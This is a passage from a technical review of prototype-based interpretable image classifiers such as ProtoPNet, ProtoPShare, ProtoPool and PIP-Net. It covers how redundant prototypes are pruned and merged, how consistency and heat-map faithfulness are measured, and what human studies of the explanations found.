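Only DAPL keeps ProtoPNet's projection step, so only its prototypes are exact copies of vectors computed from training photographs. AMP can't project its prototypes without breaking the constraint, because the vectors of real patches are rarely at right angles to each other. The patches it displays are therefore examples retrieved after training, as are those shown for the cluster averages. OPAL's prototypes are fixed axes with no associated image.

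A retrieved patch can be a poor likeness of its prototype. If the patch that AMP displays has a cosine of 0.71 with the prototype, only half of the prototype's squared length lies in the direction of that patch, and the picture does not represent the other half. Even two prototypes at right angles can retrieve the same patch, so a model with no duplicate vectors can still show the user the same picture twice. For AMP and the cluster averages, builders should print the cosine between each prototype and its displayed patch beside the picture, and count how many different patches each class displays.

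## Pruning, merging and sharing prototypes

Chen and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a pruning step to remove background prototypes, not duplicates. The step finds each prototype's $k$ nearest training patches and deletes the prototype if fewer than $\tau$ of them come from its own class. Wang and colleagues used $k = 6$ and $\tau = 3$, which keeps a woodpecker prototype if at least three of its six nearest patches come from photographs of its own species. The step usually deletes a prototype that shows a patch of sky, because its nearest patches show the sky behind many different birds.

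The rule never compares prototypes with each other, so duplicates of a distinctive part, such as a grebe's neck, easily pass it. Exact copies have the same six nearest patches, so the rule either keeps both or deletes both.

The pruning rule also deletes some good prototypes. According to *ProtoPShare*, about 30% of the prototypes it removed showed meaningful parts of the object. A prototype of a part that two species share has nearest patches from both, so it can fail the test for the same reason as a prototype of sky. The 30% figure is the researchers' own judgement, and they give examples but no rating procedure.

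Wang and colleagues applied the rule to a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, which deleted 666 prototypes and lowered accuracy on cropped bird photographs from 78.2% to 74.4%. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy to 78.0%. Unequal class totals probably explain much of the temporary loss. With only its top three prototypes, the red-bellied woodpecker in the earlier example would have 16.929 points, just 0.043 more than the red-cockaded woodpecker with all its prototypes. A class that loses many prototypes needs larger weights on the remaining ones to make up for the lost points.

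Pruning could remove every prototype from a class. To prevent this, *ProtoMIL* (2021), which classifies microscope slides, chooses pruning settings that leave both of its classes with some prototypes and reduce training accuracy as little as possible.

Hong and colleagues prune their text model, *ProtoryNet*, by deleting the prototypes that are least often the nearest to a sentence in a validation set. This rule can remove an exact copy if the software breaks ties by always picking the prototype listed first, because the second copy then never counts as the nearest. But two near-copies can each be nearest to enough sentences that the rule keeps both, while it may delete a distinct prototype for a rare phrase.

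### Resetting the weights after removing a copy

Exact copies of a prototype always have equal scores, so deleting one doesn't change the classifier's output if the builder adds all its weights, including those for other classes, to the weights of the remaining copy.

Near-copies need a correction, because their scores differ. ProtoPNet's last layer has no constant term, so the best stand-in for the deleted prototype's score $g_2$ is a multiple of the survivor's score $g_1$. Least squares over the training images gives

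$$a = \frac{\sum_x g_1(x)\,g_2(x)}{\sum_x g_1(x)^2}, \qquad w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + a\,w_2$$

The table shows an invented example with three photographs. Both prototypes start with a weight of 1, and $a$ is 0.84.

| Score of survivor | Score of deleted prototype | Original points | Points at weight 1 | Points at weight 2 | Points at weight 1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
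| 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Keeping the remaining prototype's weight at 1 loses up to 5 points, and adding the weights together overshoots by up to 1 point. Fitting the weight gives a result within 0.2 points of the original.

When several prototypes go at once, it is better to refit the whole last layer. Proto-RSet, the editing tool by Donnelly and colleagues, does this in seconds by approximating the training loss near the best weights $w^*$:

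$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, the tool searches for the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$, and issues its warning if there is none.

The same formula explains why duplicates are cheap to remove. Take two prototypes for which

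$$H = h\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\rho$ measures how far they can replace each other. Setting $w_1$ to zero and re-optimising raises the other weight by $\rho w_1$ and the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h w_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. With $\rho = 0.95$ and weights of 1, the survivor's weight rises to 1.95, and the loss rises by only a tenth of what deletion without any adjustment would cost. For exact copies, the cost is zero.

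In a user study, 31 people removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each that matched coloured squares in the training photographs. Donnelly and colleagues then applied several methods to the same deletions.

| Method | Change in validation accuracy (points) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| Penalise the weights and refit the last layer | −0.6 | 8.4 |
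| Proto-RSet | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Retrain with ProtoPDebug | +0.8 | 93.7 |

These prototypes were faulty rather than redundant, but skipping the refit clearly made the results worse. Results from retraining with ProtoPDebug also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The method in the second row only penalises the unwanted weights, so "removed" prototypes can keep some influence. Fixing those weights at exactly zero when refitting by hand avoids this.

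Donnelly and colleagues also edited a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes either focused outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned against removing the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. They do not report how many of the nine were duplicates, so the result is stronger evidence for removing flawed prototypes in general than for removing duplicates in particular.

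### Merging prototypes across classes

Duplicates can also occur between classes. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow have similar eyes, but ProtoPNet gives each species its own eye prototype. Comparing the prototypes' vectors may not reveal this duplication, because Sep and the negative weights push each prototype away from patches of other species. The backbone can reduce the loss by giving the two eyes different features, so prototypes that look alike to a person end up far apart.

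*ProtoPShare* therefore compares how prototypes respond. For two prototypes $p$ and $\tilde p$, it uses the similarity scores on all the training images:

$$S(p, \tilde p) = \sum_x \big(g(x,p) - g(x,\tilde p)\big)^2, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{1}{S(p,\tilde p)}$$

For exact copies, $S$ is zero and the similarity is infinite, so in practice it is easier to rank pairs by $S$, smallest first. Exact copies within a class then come at the top of the list. Starting from a trained ProtoPNet, the method repeats three steps:

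1. Find the most similar pairs, enough to merge about 5% of the prototypes.
2. In each pair, delete $p$ and add its weight for every class to the corresponding weight of $\tilde p$.
3. Refit the last layer for 25 iterations.

Merging prototypes across classes can remove evidence that distinguishes the classes. Suppose a photograph of a Henslow's sparrow scores 5 on that species' eye prototype and 3 on the Lincoln's sparrow eye prototype, both with weight 1. These prototypes give the correct species a 2-point lead. If the merge deletes the Henslow's prototype, both species get 3 points from the remaining one and the lead disappears. This is reasonable if the eyes look the same, but it discards useful evidence if they differ in a way an expert would use.

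The measure is also biased towards merging weak prototypes. Suppose two unrelated prototypes respond weakly to everything, and their scores differ by 0.2 on each of the 5,994 training photographs, giving an $S$ of about 240. Two head prototypes from similar species might differ by 3 points on the 60 photographs of their own species and by 0.1 on the rest, giving an $S$ of about 600, so the method would merge the unrelated pair first. Looking at the pictures of each pair before merging would catch this.

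Users tended to prefer the pairs chosen by response. In a study, 57 people gave 285 answers. They rated these pairs more consistent than the pairs closest in feature space in 195 answers, favoured the closest pairs in 61, and were undecided in 29. The questionnaire had four versions with five questions each, so the answers cover only about 20 comparisons.

The table compares ProtoPShare with a ProtoPNet trained from the start with the same number of prototypes. Both use CUB-200-2011, and ProtoPShare always starts from 2,000 prototypes.

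| Backbone | Final number of prototypes | ProtoPNet accuracy (%) | ProtoPShare accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.2 | 74.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.8 | 76.5 |

Training many prototypes and merging them worked better than training few, although the 46.2% for training few looks like a failed or badly tuned run. Merging still lowered accuracy. The merged version scored 4.5 points below the 79.2% that Chen and colleagues reported for the full ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. Going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 also removes far more than duplicates, since the model in which Nauta and colleagues counted duplicates in 2020 had at most 63 surplus exact copies.

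Merging 5% of the prototypes per step preserved accuracy better than merging 10% or 15%. With ResNet-34, refitting only the last layer gave 74.7% accuracy, while also adjusting the prototypes gave 65.9% and adjusting the whole network gave 63.6%.

Stable accuracy does not prove that the merged prototypes had the same meaning. In the same experiments, merging random pairs worked surprisingly well even after it had removed half the prototypes, so the refit can evidently compensate for many bad merges.

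### What the merging theorem guarantees

*ProtoPShare* adapts the projection theorem of Chen and colleagues to merging. If class $k$ has $n_k$ prototypes that merge into those of other classes, then under certain conditions its total changes by at most

$$\Delta_k = n_k \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

in the harmful direction, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. An image keeps its label if its lead is at least $\Delta_c$ for the correct class plus the largest $\Delta_k$ of any other class.

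The product inside the logarithm lies between 2 and 2.25, so each merged prototype adds between 0.69 and 0.81 to the bound. With ResNet-34, the method removed 1,600 prototypes, an average of eight per class. If every class lost eight, the theorem would guarantee an unchanged prediction only for images with a lead of more than 11 points. The bound is far too conservative for near-identical prototypes, since merging them changes almost nothing.

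The conditions are a more serious problem, because they require the two prototypes to be close in feature space relative to the distance between $p$ and its nearest patch. For the wrong classes, the merged prototypes can be at most about a fifth of that distance apart. If the nearest patch is 0.5 away, $\tilde p$ has to lie within about 0.09 of $p$. But ProtoPShare is designed to merge prototypes that are far apart, and the theorem does not cover those merges.

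The conditions fail even for close pairs if they are read literally. *ProtoPShare* defines the nearest patch over the whole training set, and after projection every prototype coincides with a training patch. The distance from a prototype to its nearest patch is therefore zero, and the condition for wrong classes would require $\lVert p - \tilde p\rVert$ to be negative. The proof works if "nearest patch" means the nearest one in the image the model is classifying, as in the original theorem.

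Even then, the bound excludes the images with the best matches. Suppose a photograph contains a patch identical to $p$, which scores 9.2, and $p$ merges into a prototype 0.15 away. If no other patch is closer to that prototype, the score falls to 3.8. This loss of 5.4 points is nearly seven times the largest loss the bound allows per merge.

A simpler guarantee follows from the measure $S$. The two prototypes' scores differ by at most $\sqrt{S}$ on any training image, so before the refit, a merge changes a class total by at most the deleted prototype's weight times $\sqrt{S}$. For a pair with $S = 1$ and a weight of 1, the change is at most one point. For new images, the builder can measure the change on a validation set.

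### Choosing from a common pool

ProtoPool shares prototypes from the start of training. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) uses a pool of 202 prototypes for 200 bird species. Each species has ten slots, and each slot has a distribution $q$ over the whole pool. The slot's score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by $q$.

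At first, every prototype has a share of about 0.005 in every slot. Training then concentrates each slot's shares on one prototype using the Gumbel-softmax, a version of softmax that adds random noise and has an adjustable temperature. As the temperature falls, that prototype's share approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

Without a further rule, a species could fill several slots with the same prototype. ProtoPool penalises this with the cosine between the slots of each class:

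$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert q_j\rVert}$$

Two slots add 1 to the penalty if they both choose prototype 17, and nothing if they choose 17 and 52. On CUB-200-2011, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 82.4%. Replacing the Gumbel softmax with ordinary softmax lowered it to 80.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 65.1%.

The penalty compares a class's choices of prototypes but not the prototypes themselves. If prototypes 17 and 52 both show a grebe's neck, a class can choose both without being penalized, so the penalty alone does not explain ProtoPool's high Distinctiveness in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. When Rymarczyk and colleagues used ordinary softmax, the prototypes usually converged to a single point, even with a stronger separation term. The gradient account predicts this, because prototypes with nearly equal shares in every slot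 get nearly equal pushes.

In the model for 196 types of car, which has a pool of 195 prototypes, an average of 2.73 classes share each prototype. Each class therefore has only about 2.7 different prototypes on average, although it has ten slots. Either many slots never settled on a single prototype, or several slots in the same class settled on the same one.

### Leaving most prototypes unused

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses the backbone's channels as prototypes and reduces their number through its class weights. It starts with 768 candidate prototypes for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Every class can use every prototype, with weights that are zero or positive.

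During training, the network replaces each class total $s_k$ with $\log(s_k^2 + 1)$ before the softmax. The probability of class $k$ then becomes

$$\pi_k = \frac{s_k^2 + 1}{\sum_j (s_j^2 + 1)}$$

Suppose three classes have totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, and the second class is correct. Ordinary softmax gives that class a probability of 98%, which leaves little to gain from lowering the other totals. The PIP-Net formula gives it only 85%. Cutting the two wrong totals to zero would raise this to 96%, as much as doubling the correct total would. Training therefore reduces many unneeded weights to zero, and a prototype with no positive weight for any class drops out of the model. More than 99% of the weights in the finished models were zero.

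PIP-Net also discourages exact copies directly. One of its losses compares the same patch in two altered versions of a photograph and is zero only if a single prototype has the whole share in both. If $n$ identical prototypes split the patch equally, the loss is $\log n$, or 0.69 for two copies. Two prototypes can still avoid this penalty if they respond to different photographs, for example if one matches necks in bright light and the other matches necks in shade.

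The table gives results on CUB-200-2011. The figures for pruned ProtoPNet come from the comparison by Rymarczyk and colleagues.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, pruned | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 731 | 82.0 |
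| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 84.3 |

With ResNet-34, sharing from the start was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than merging afterwards and used half as many prototypes. The advantage depends on the backbone, and ProtoPool reached only 73.6% with DenseNet-121. Rymarczyk and colleagues claim the highest accuracy on the bird photographs, but their table lists TesNet at 82.7% with ResNet-34 and 2,000 prototypes.

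The total number of prototypes is also a poor guide to how much a user has to read. PIP-Net has more prototypes than ProtoPool, but its typical explanation of the predicted class contains only four or five of them.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) combines shared prototypes with pruning. It learns roughly ten prototypes per class from the features of a frozen backbone, without labels, and then fits weights that let any class use any prototype. An optional last step keeps only the largest weights of each class and deletes the prototypes that no class uses. With ResNet-50, the model reached 82.5% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 84.5% for the plain network. Keeping the largest weights does not remove duplicates, though, because two copies of a heavily weighted prototype can both survive and displace a distinct one with a smaller weight.

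Sharing and merging can go too far and leave one prototype that stands for two different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a fix for PIP-Net. It looks for separate clusters among the patches that match a prototype, copies the prototype, and trains only the original and the copy until each matches one cluster. The copy starts with the same class weights as the original, which keeps predictions roughly stable because PIP-Net's softmax splits the match between the two. In ProtoPNet, each would need half the original weight.

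### When to merge, delete or retrain

The invented waterbird class from the audit shows how to choose.

Prototypes 1 and 2 are exact copies, so the builder can merge them by adding their weights, without refitting. Prototypes 3 and 4 are near-copies of these, so the builder can include them in the merge using fitted weights. The builder can merge wing prototypes 6 and 7 with each other in the same way, and keep prototype 5, which responds to the neck's colour.

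Prototypes 9 and 10 show water, which is a bad reason for choosing the class, so the builder should delete both rather than merge them. Merging would keep the bad reason and give it twice the weight. After deleting them, the builder should fix their weights at zero and refit the last layer, since the class has lost a fifth of its points. If accuracy then falls sharply, the model was relying on the water and needs retraining.

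Four prototypes remain, for the shape of the neck, its colour, the wing and the head. The explanation is shorter but covers no more of the bird, because changing weights cannot add a prototype for the tail or a foot. Proto-RSet can extend a model by drawing random training patches as new prototypes and recomputing the weights. Many random patches will show background or a part the class already has, so a model builder who knows which part is missing could pick the patch by hand. If many classes lack important parts, retraining with one of the designs that spread prototypes out makes more sense.

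After any edit, the builder should compare the old and new models image by image, because accuracy can stay the same when the edit corrects some predictions and breaks as many others. Merging exact copies should leave every class total the same up to rounding error. If a total changes by more than that, either the two prototypes were not exact copies or some of the weights went to the wrong class.

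## Checking that distinct prototypes are meaningful

After the merging and deleting, the invented waterbird class has four distinct prototypes, which the builder calls neck shape, neck colour, wing and head, but those names are still guesses. The "wing" prototype could match the wing in one photograph and the belly in the next. Its score could depend on pixels outside the highlighted box, or on a property of the image that people cannot see. Measures of duplication can miss all of these faults, because the faults don't make two prototypes more alike. Comprehensiveness and Coverage catch prototypes that lie on the background, but only if the highlighted regions are right.

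### Keeping to one part

Huang, Xue and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, defined consistency and stability using the 15 labelled body parts in CUB-200-2011. Both scores begin with the same three steps:

1. Enlarge the prototype's activation map to the size of the image and find the peak.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak, about a tenth of the area of a 224-pixel image.
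3. Record which labelled parts lie inside the box as a list $o_j(x)$ of 15 ones and zeros.

A prototype is consistent if at least one part lies in its box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its class. For a species with 29 test photographs, that means 24 of them. The model's consistency is the share of its $M$ prototypes that pass:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i\ \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} o_{j,i}(x) \ge 0.8\Big\}$$

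Here $X_j$ contains the test photographs of the prototype's class, $i$ runs over the 15 parts, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Stability is the share of photographs in which the list stays exactly the same after adding random noise $\xi$ with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaged over all prototypes:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \mathbb{1}\{o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\}$$

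A prototype that always matches the background fails the consistency test, because its lists contain only zeros. But its stability is 100%, because the list for the noisy copy is also all zeros. The two lists are equal even if the noise moved the match from the sky to a branch. The table applies the formulas to four invented prototypes.

| Where the prototype lands | Consistency test | Stability |
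|---|---|---|
| Always on the head, with or without noise | Pass | 100% |
| Always on background, with or without noise | Fail | 100% |
| On the head in half the photographs and the wing in the rest, unaffected by noise | Fail | 100% |
| On the head in clean photographs and the wing in noisy ones | Pass | 0% |

Stability therefore means little without consistency. An auditor can correct the stability measure by counting only the photographs in which the original box contains at least one part, and reporting how many photographs this excludes.

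The consistency test can also fail a good prototype, because the formula divides by all the photographs, including those in which the part is hidden. If the tail is visible in only 20 of 29 photographs, a prototype that finds it in all 20 reaches 69% and fails, unless some other part is usually in the box too. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), who introduced PixPNet in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, count only the photographs in which the part is visible. They also point out that the box is the same size for every network, whatever area a latent patch covers.

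Huang and colleagues tested several models on CUB-200-2011. The table gives their results with a ResNet-34 backbone, in percent. EvalProtoPNet is their own model.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

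Only about one in seven ProtoPNet prototypes consistently kept to one object part, though the share reached 31.6% with the best of the five backbones. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo moved between the wing, the belly and the feet. A consistency score doesn't detect duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues tested EvalProtoPNet with three prototypes per class on another backbone, its Distinctiveness was only 25.7%, so its prototypes may have been consistent partly because they all kept to the same part.

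When a dataset has no labelled parts, people can do the labelling. For each prototype, *Tell me why* (2025) sampled 50 random images in which the prototype had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fell into a single category, and 17 prototypes reached 100%. One prototype responded to text in the picture, such as a photographer's signature, which is a poor basis for identifying a bird even if the prototype is perfectly consistent.

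### Whether the highlighted region is the one that mattered

All these checks assume that enlarging the activation map shows which pixels produced the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They hid the highlighted pixels, starting with the most strongly highlighted, until they had covered 2% of the image. If those pixels produced the match, the similarity at that cell of the grid should fall sharply.

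They compared the enlarged map with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the backbone's layers to the pixels. They also measured how many prototypes seemed to miss the bird, with less than 5% of their highlighted pixels on it. Besides ProtoPNet, they tested ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The table shows results for the training patches that represent the prototypes. The "similarity left" columns give an average over all the amounts hidden, up to 2%, calculated from the published areas under the curve.

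| Model | Similarity left, enlarged map | Similarity left, PRP | Seem to miss the bird, enlarged map | Seem to miss the bird, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, whole photographs | 98.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped photographs | 39.0% | 31.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped photographs | 41.0% | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.0% |

For ProtoTree, hiding the highlighted pixels made almost no difference, so the highlighting was in the wrong place. More than a third of its prototypes seemed to show background, but only one did when PRP was used to locate them. The error was much smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs were cropped, which left less background to highlight by mistake. With VGG-19, a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes were outside the bird even when located with PRP, so some prototypes did show background.

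This matters for the two water prototypes that the builder deleted from the waterbird class. If the highlighted water lay beside the bird, the score might have come from the bird's outline, and the builder would have deleted good evidence. Running PRP before the deletion would have shown which part of the image produced the score. An imprecise map sometimes hides a real fault instead, such as a watermark on all the photographs of one class.

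### How much of the image a latent patch can draw on

Carmichael and colleagues make a more basic objection about the receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect a latent patch. The receptive field grows with depth because each convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring cells. By the last layer, it averages 100% of the image in most of the backbones used for these models, and about 70% in VGG-19, which has the smallest. A box around 5% of the pixels therefore gives a false impression of precision, because a patch "at the beak" may also depend on the tail.

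Training also does not force a cell in the top left of the grid to represent the top left of the photograph. A network could swap the rows and columns of its grid without changing any similarity score, but the highlighted regions would be in the wrong place.

However, the receptive field is only an outer limit, and most of the influence can come from a small part of it. In the sanity checks with ResNet-50, hiding less than 2% of the pixels, in the order given by PRP, removed over 80% of the average ProtoPNet prototype's similarity. With VGG-19, it took about 7%. The claim that these models compare whole images therefore overstates what they usually do, though they are able to do it.

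PixPNet limits the receptive field by taking latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone. To draw a heat map, it assigns each pixel the highest similarity among the cells whose receptive fields include that pixel. The table shows results on uncropped bird photographs, in percent. Each row is one trained model, and the last two columns differ only in how the region was drawn.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Consistency, enlarged map | Consistency, receptive-field map |
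|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 48.1 | 66.9 |
| VGG-16, later layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| VGG-19, later layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 45.8 | 47.6 |

A receptive field of 9.7% is a square about 70 pixels wide, which could reasonably cover a bird's head. The version with this receptive field is nearly 5 percentage points less accurate than the VGG-19 version. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only model of this kind that truly localises to object parts, but their most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100%, so their objection to ProtoPNet applies fully to that version too.

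PixPNet also changes projection to avoid duplicates. If two prototypes would take the same training patch, or patches from the same photograph, one of them takes the next most similar patch instead. This prevents exact copies, but two prototypes can still be near-duplicates from different photographs, such as the heads of two different woodpeckers. Counting source patches does not detect these near-duplicates either.

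### What this does to measures of duplication

In the PixPNet table, redrawing the regions raised the VGG-16 model's consistency by 25 points without changing any prototypes. Any measure of duplication that uses the same maps could have the same error. These measures include Spatial Prototype Collapse, the Distinctiveness Score, the overlap scores of Schlinge and colleagues, and the redundancy term of Lin and Wright.

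Comparing prototypes by their maps can mislead in either direction. Two prototypes may peak in separate cells while both draw on the head, so they look distinct even though they share their evidence. Two prototypes may also peak in the same cell while one responds to information from the beak and the other to information from the wing, so they look like duplicates even though they are not. The count of source patches, the distances between vectors and the correlations between scores do not use maps, so this error does not affect them.

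A cross-deletion test would avoid most of the problem. Suppose prototype A scores 6.0 on a photograph and prototype B scores 5.0, with separate boxes. The auditor hides the 2% of pixels that PRP ranks highest for A, and A's score falls to 1.0. The two prototypes share their evidence, despite the separate boxes, if B's score falls to 1.2, but not if it stays at 4.8. One pass through the network scores every prototype, so for a class with ten prototypes, ten masked copies of a photograph cover all 45 pairs.

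### Similar to the network but not to a person

Even a correctly placed region doesn't show what about it the network matched to the prototype. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that prototype explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition with a ProtoPNet trained on CUB-200-2011.

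To find patches that only the network scores as similar, researchers started with a photograph in which a head prototype correctly matched the head. They then searched for a faint change to the pixels, at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, that would move the match. In one example, the prototype matched the bird's stomach after the change, with a higher score than the head had received. The photograph looked the same to a person, and the network still classified the species correctly.

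They repeated the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each of the five strongest prototypes. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Noise like this does not occur by accident, so the experiment shows that prototypes can be moved, but not how often they move in ordinary photographs.

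The other experiment is more worrying for people building a classifier, because the same problem could arise in an ordinary project whose pictures came from two sources. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG at 20% quality and trained on the mixture. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice. The table shows accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training photographs, and on the original test photographs.

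| Backbone | Same compression as in training (%) | Original photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The network had learned to recognise half the species partly by the compression of their images. Its explanations still paired heads and wings with similar ones, and did not show that the network was using compression.

The hardest case for an audit of duplicates is when prototypes that look distinct all get their scores from the same compression artifacts. Ten prototypes could show ten different body parts, with separate boxes and orthogonal vectors, and the user would see ten reasons for a classification when there is only one. An auditor can test for this by re-saving the test photographs at a different compression quality and checking whether the scores of a class's prototypes fall together.

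The remedy also has little effect on accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the images in every training batch, accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3% with ResNet-18, slightly above the ordinary model's 75.8%. With ResNet-34 it was 77.7%, about 2 points below the ordinary model. The scores became much steadier, though some of the problem remained. Other differences between sources, such as lighting or the type of camera, would need the same treatment, and whoever builds the model has to anticipate them.

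### What the arithmetic does and does not secure

Defenders of these models reasonably reply that the total score for a class still comes from the displayed comparisons. Chen and colleagues contrast this with methods that look for prototypes in a network that has already been trained, where the prototypes play no part in the classification. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute this, and present their paper as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes.

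Prototype scores let an auditor measure how much a suspect prototype matters, which a heat map drawn after the prediction can't do. If a prototype contributes 4.4 points, deleting it lowers the total by exactly 4.4. Any fault in the model also has to affect the prediction through a score that the auditor can inspect.

But the guarantee covers only the numbers, not the pictures beside them. In the compression experiment, the similarity scores added up correctly, yet the reader would still have drawn the wrong conclusion. The sum also doesn't show whether two rows are independent reasons. The sign of each row needs checking too, because Huang and colleagues found that fitting ProtoPNet's last layer gives some prototypes negative weights for their own class, so a strong match with a woodpecker prototype can lower the woodpecker score.

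Chen and colleagues also state that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing. This is compatible with a consistency of 15%, because the nearest patches are the prototype's best matches in the whole dataset, while consistency is measured on every test photograph of the class. So a user who judges a prototype by its best matches will expect too much of it on an ordinary photograph.

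### How people judge the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For ProtoPNet, participants saw bird photographs without species names, and the matched patches without scores or weights.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four species and chose the one they believed was right. With ProtoPNet, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The figure was 33.8% for ProtoTree and 71.2% for GradCAM, which draws a heat map after the model has made its prediction. The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree figures for the distinction task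 cover only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so they don't measure how well participants spot errors.

Participants also rated how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, or practically zero. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant, and conclude that the model measures similarity differently from people. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported p-values suggest the correlations were calculated from only ten points, presumably the ten places in ProtoPNet's list of prototypes. With ten points, a negative correlation is significant only if it is beyond about −0.63. If place 1 is the model's best match, a negative correlation means agreement, so the data are compatible with both no agreement and quite a lot.

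Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili provide better support for the conclusion in a larger comparison, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They criticise *HIVE* for its small scale, its fine-grained ratings and its rectangular patches, which can cover far more than the area that matched. They trained six prototype models on birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and outlined the strongest part of each activation map instead of using rectangles. Crowdworkers who passed a qualification test saw two examples at a time and could accept either, both or neither. In a separate task, they saw a model's ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the model had chosen. The table shows four of the six models.

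| Model | Prototypes accepted as meaningful (%) | Matches accepted as similar (%) | Model's class guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |

TesNet is the clearest example of why distinct prototypes are not enough. It penalises similar prototypes, and nearly all of its prototypes made sense on their own. An auditor who looked only at the prototypes would approve the model, even though people rejected more than half of its matches.

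The last column should be read with care because each prototype carried a class number and a confidence level. A participant could find the answer by counting which number came up most, without looking at the birds. Five copies of a neck prototype would list the same number five times and make the task easier, so duplicates could raise a model's score. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph for which using only the ten strongest prototypes would have changed the model's decision. For ProtoPool, this excluded 88% of the bird photographs.

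### Showing several patches for one prototype

A single patch is ambiguous, because a red head is red, round and feathered all at once. Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), replace each prototype vector with a ball around a centre $c$. In the version based on ProtoPNet, the score for a latent patch $z$ is

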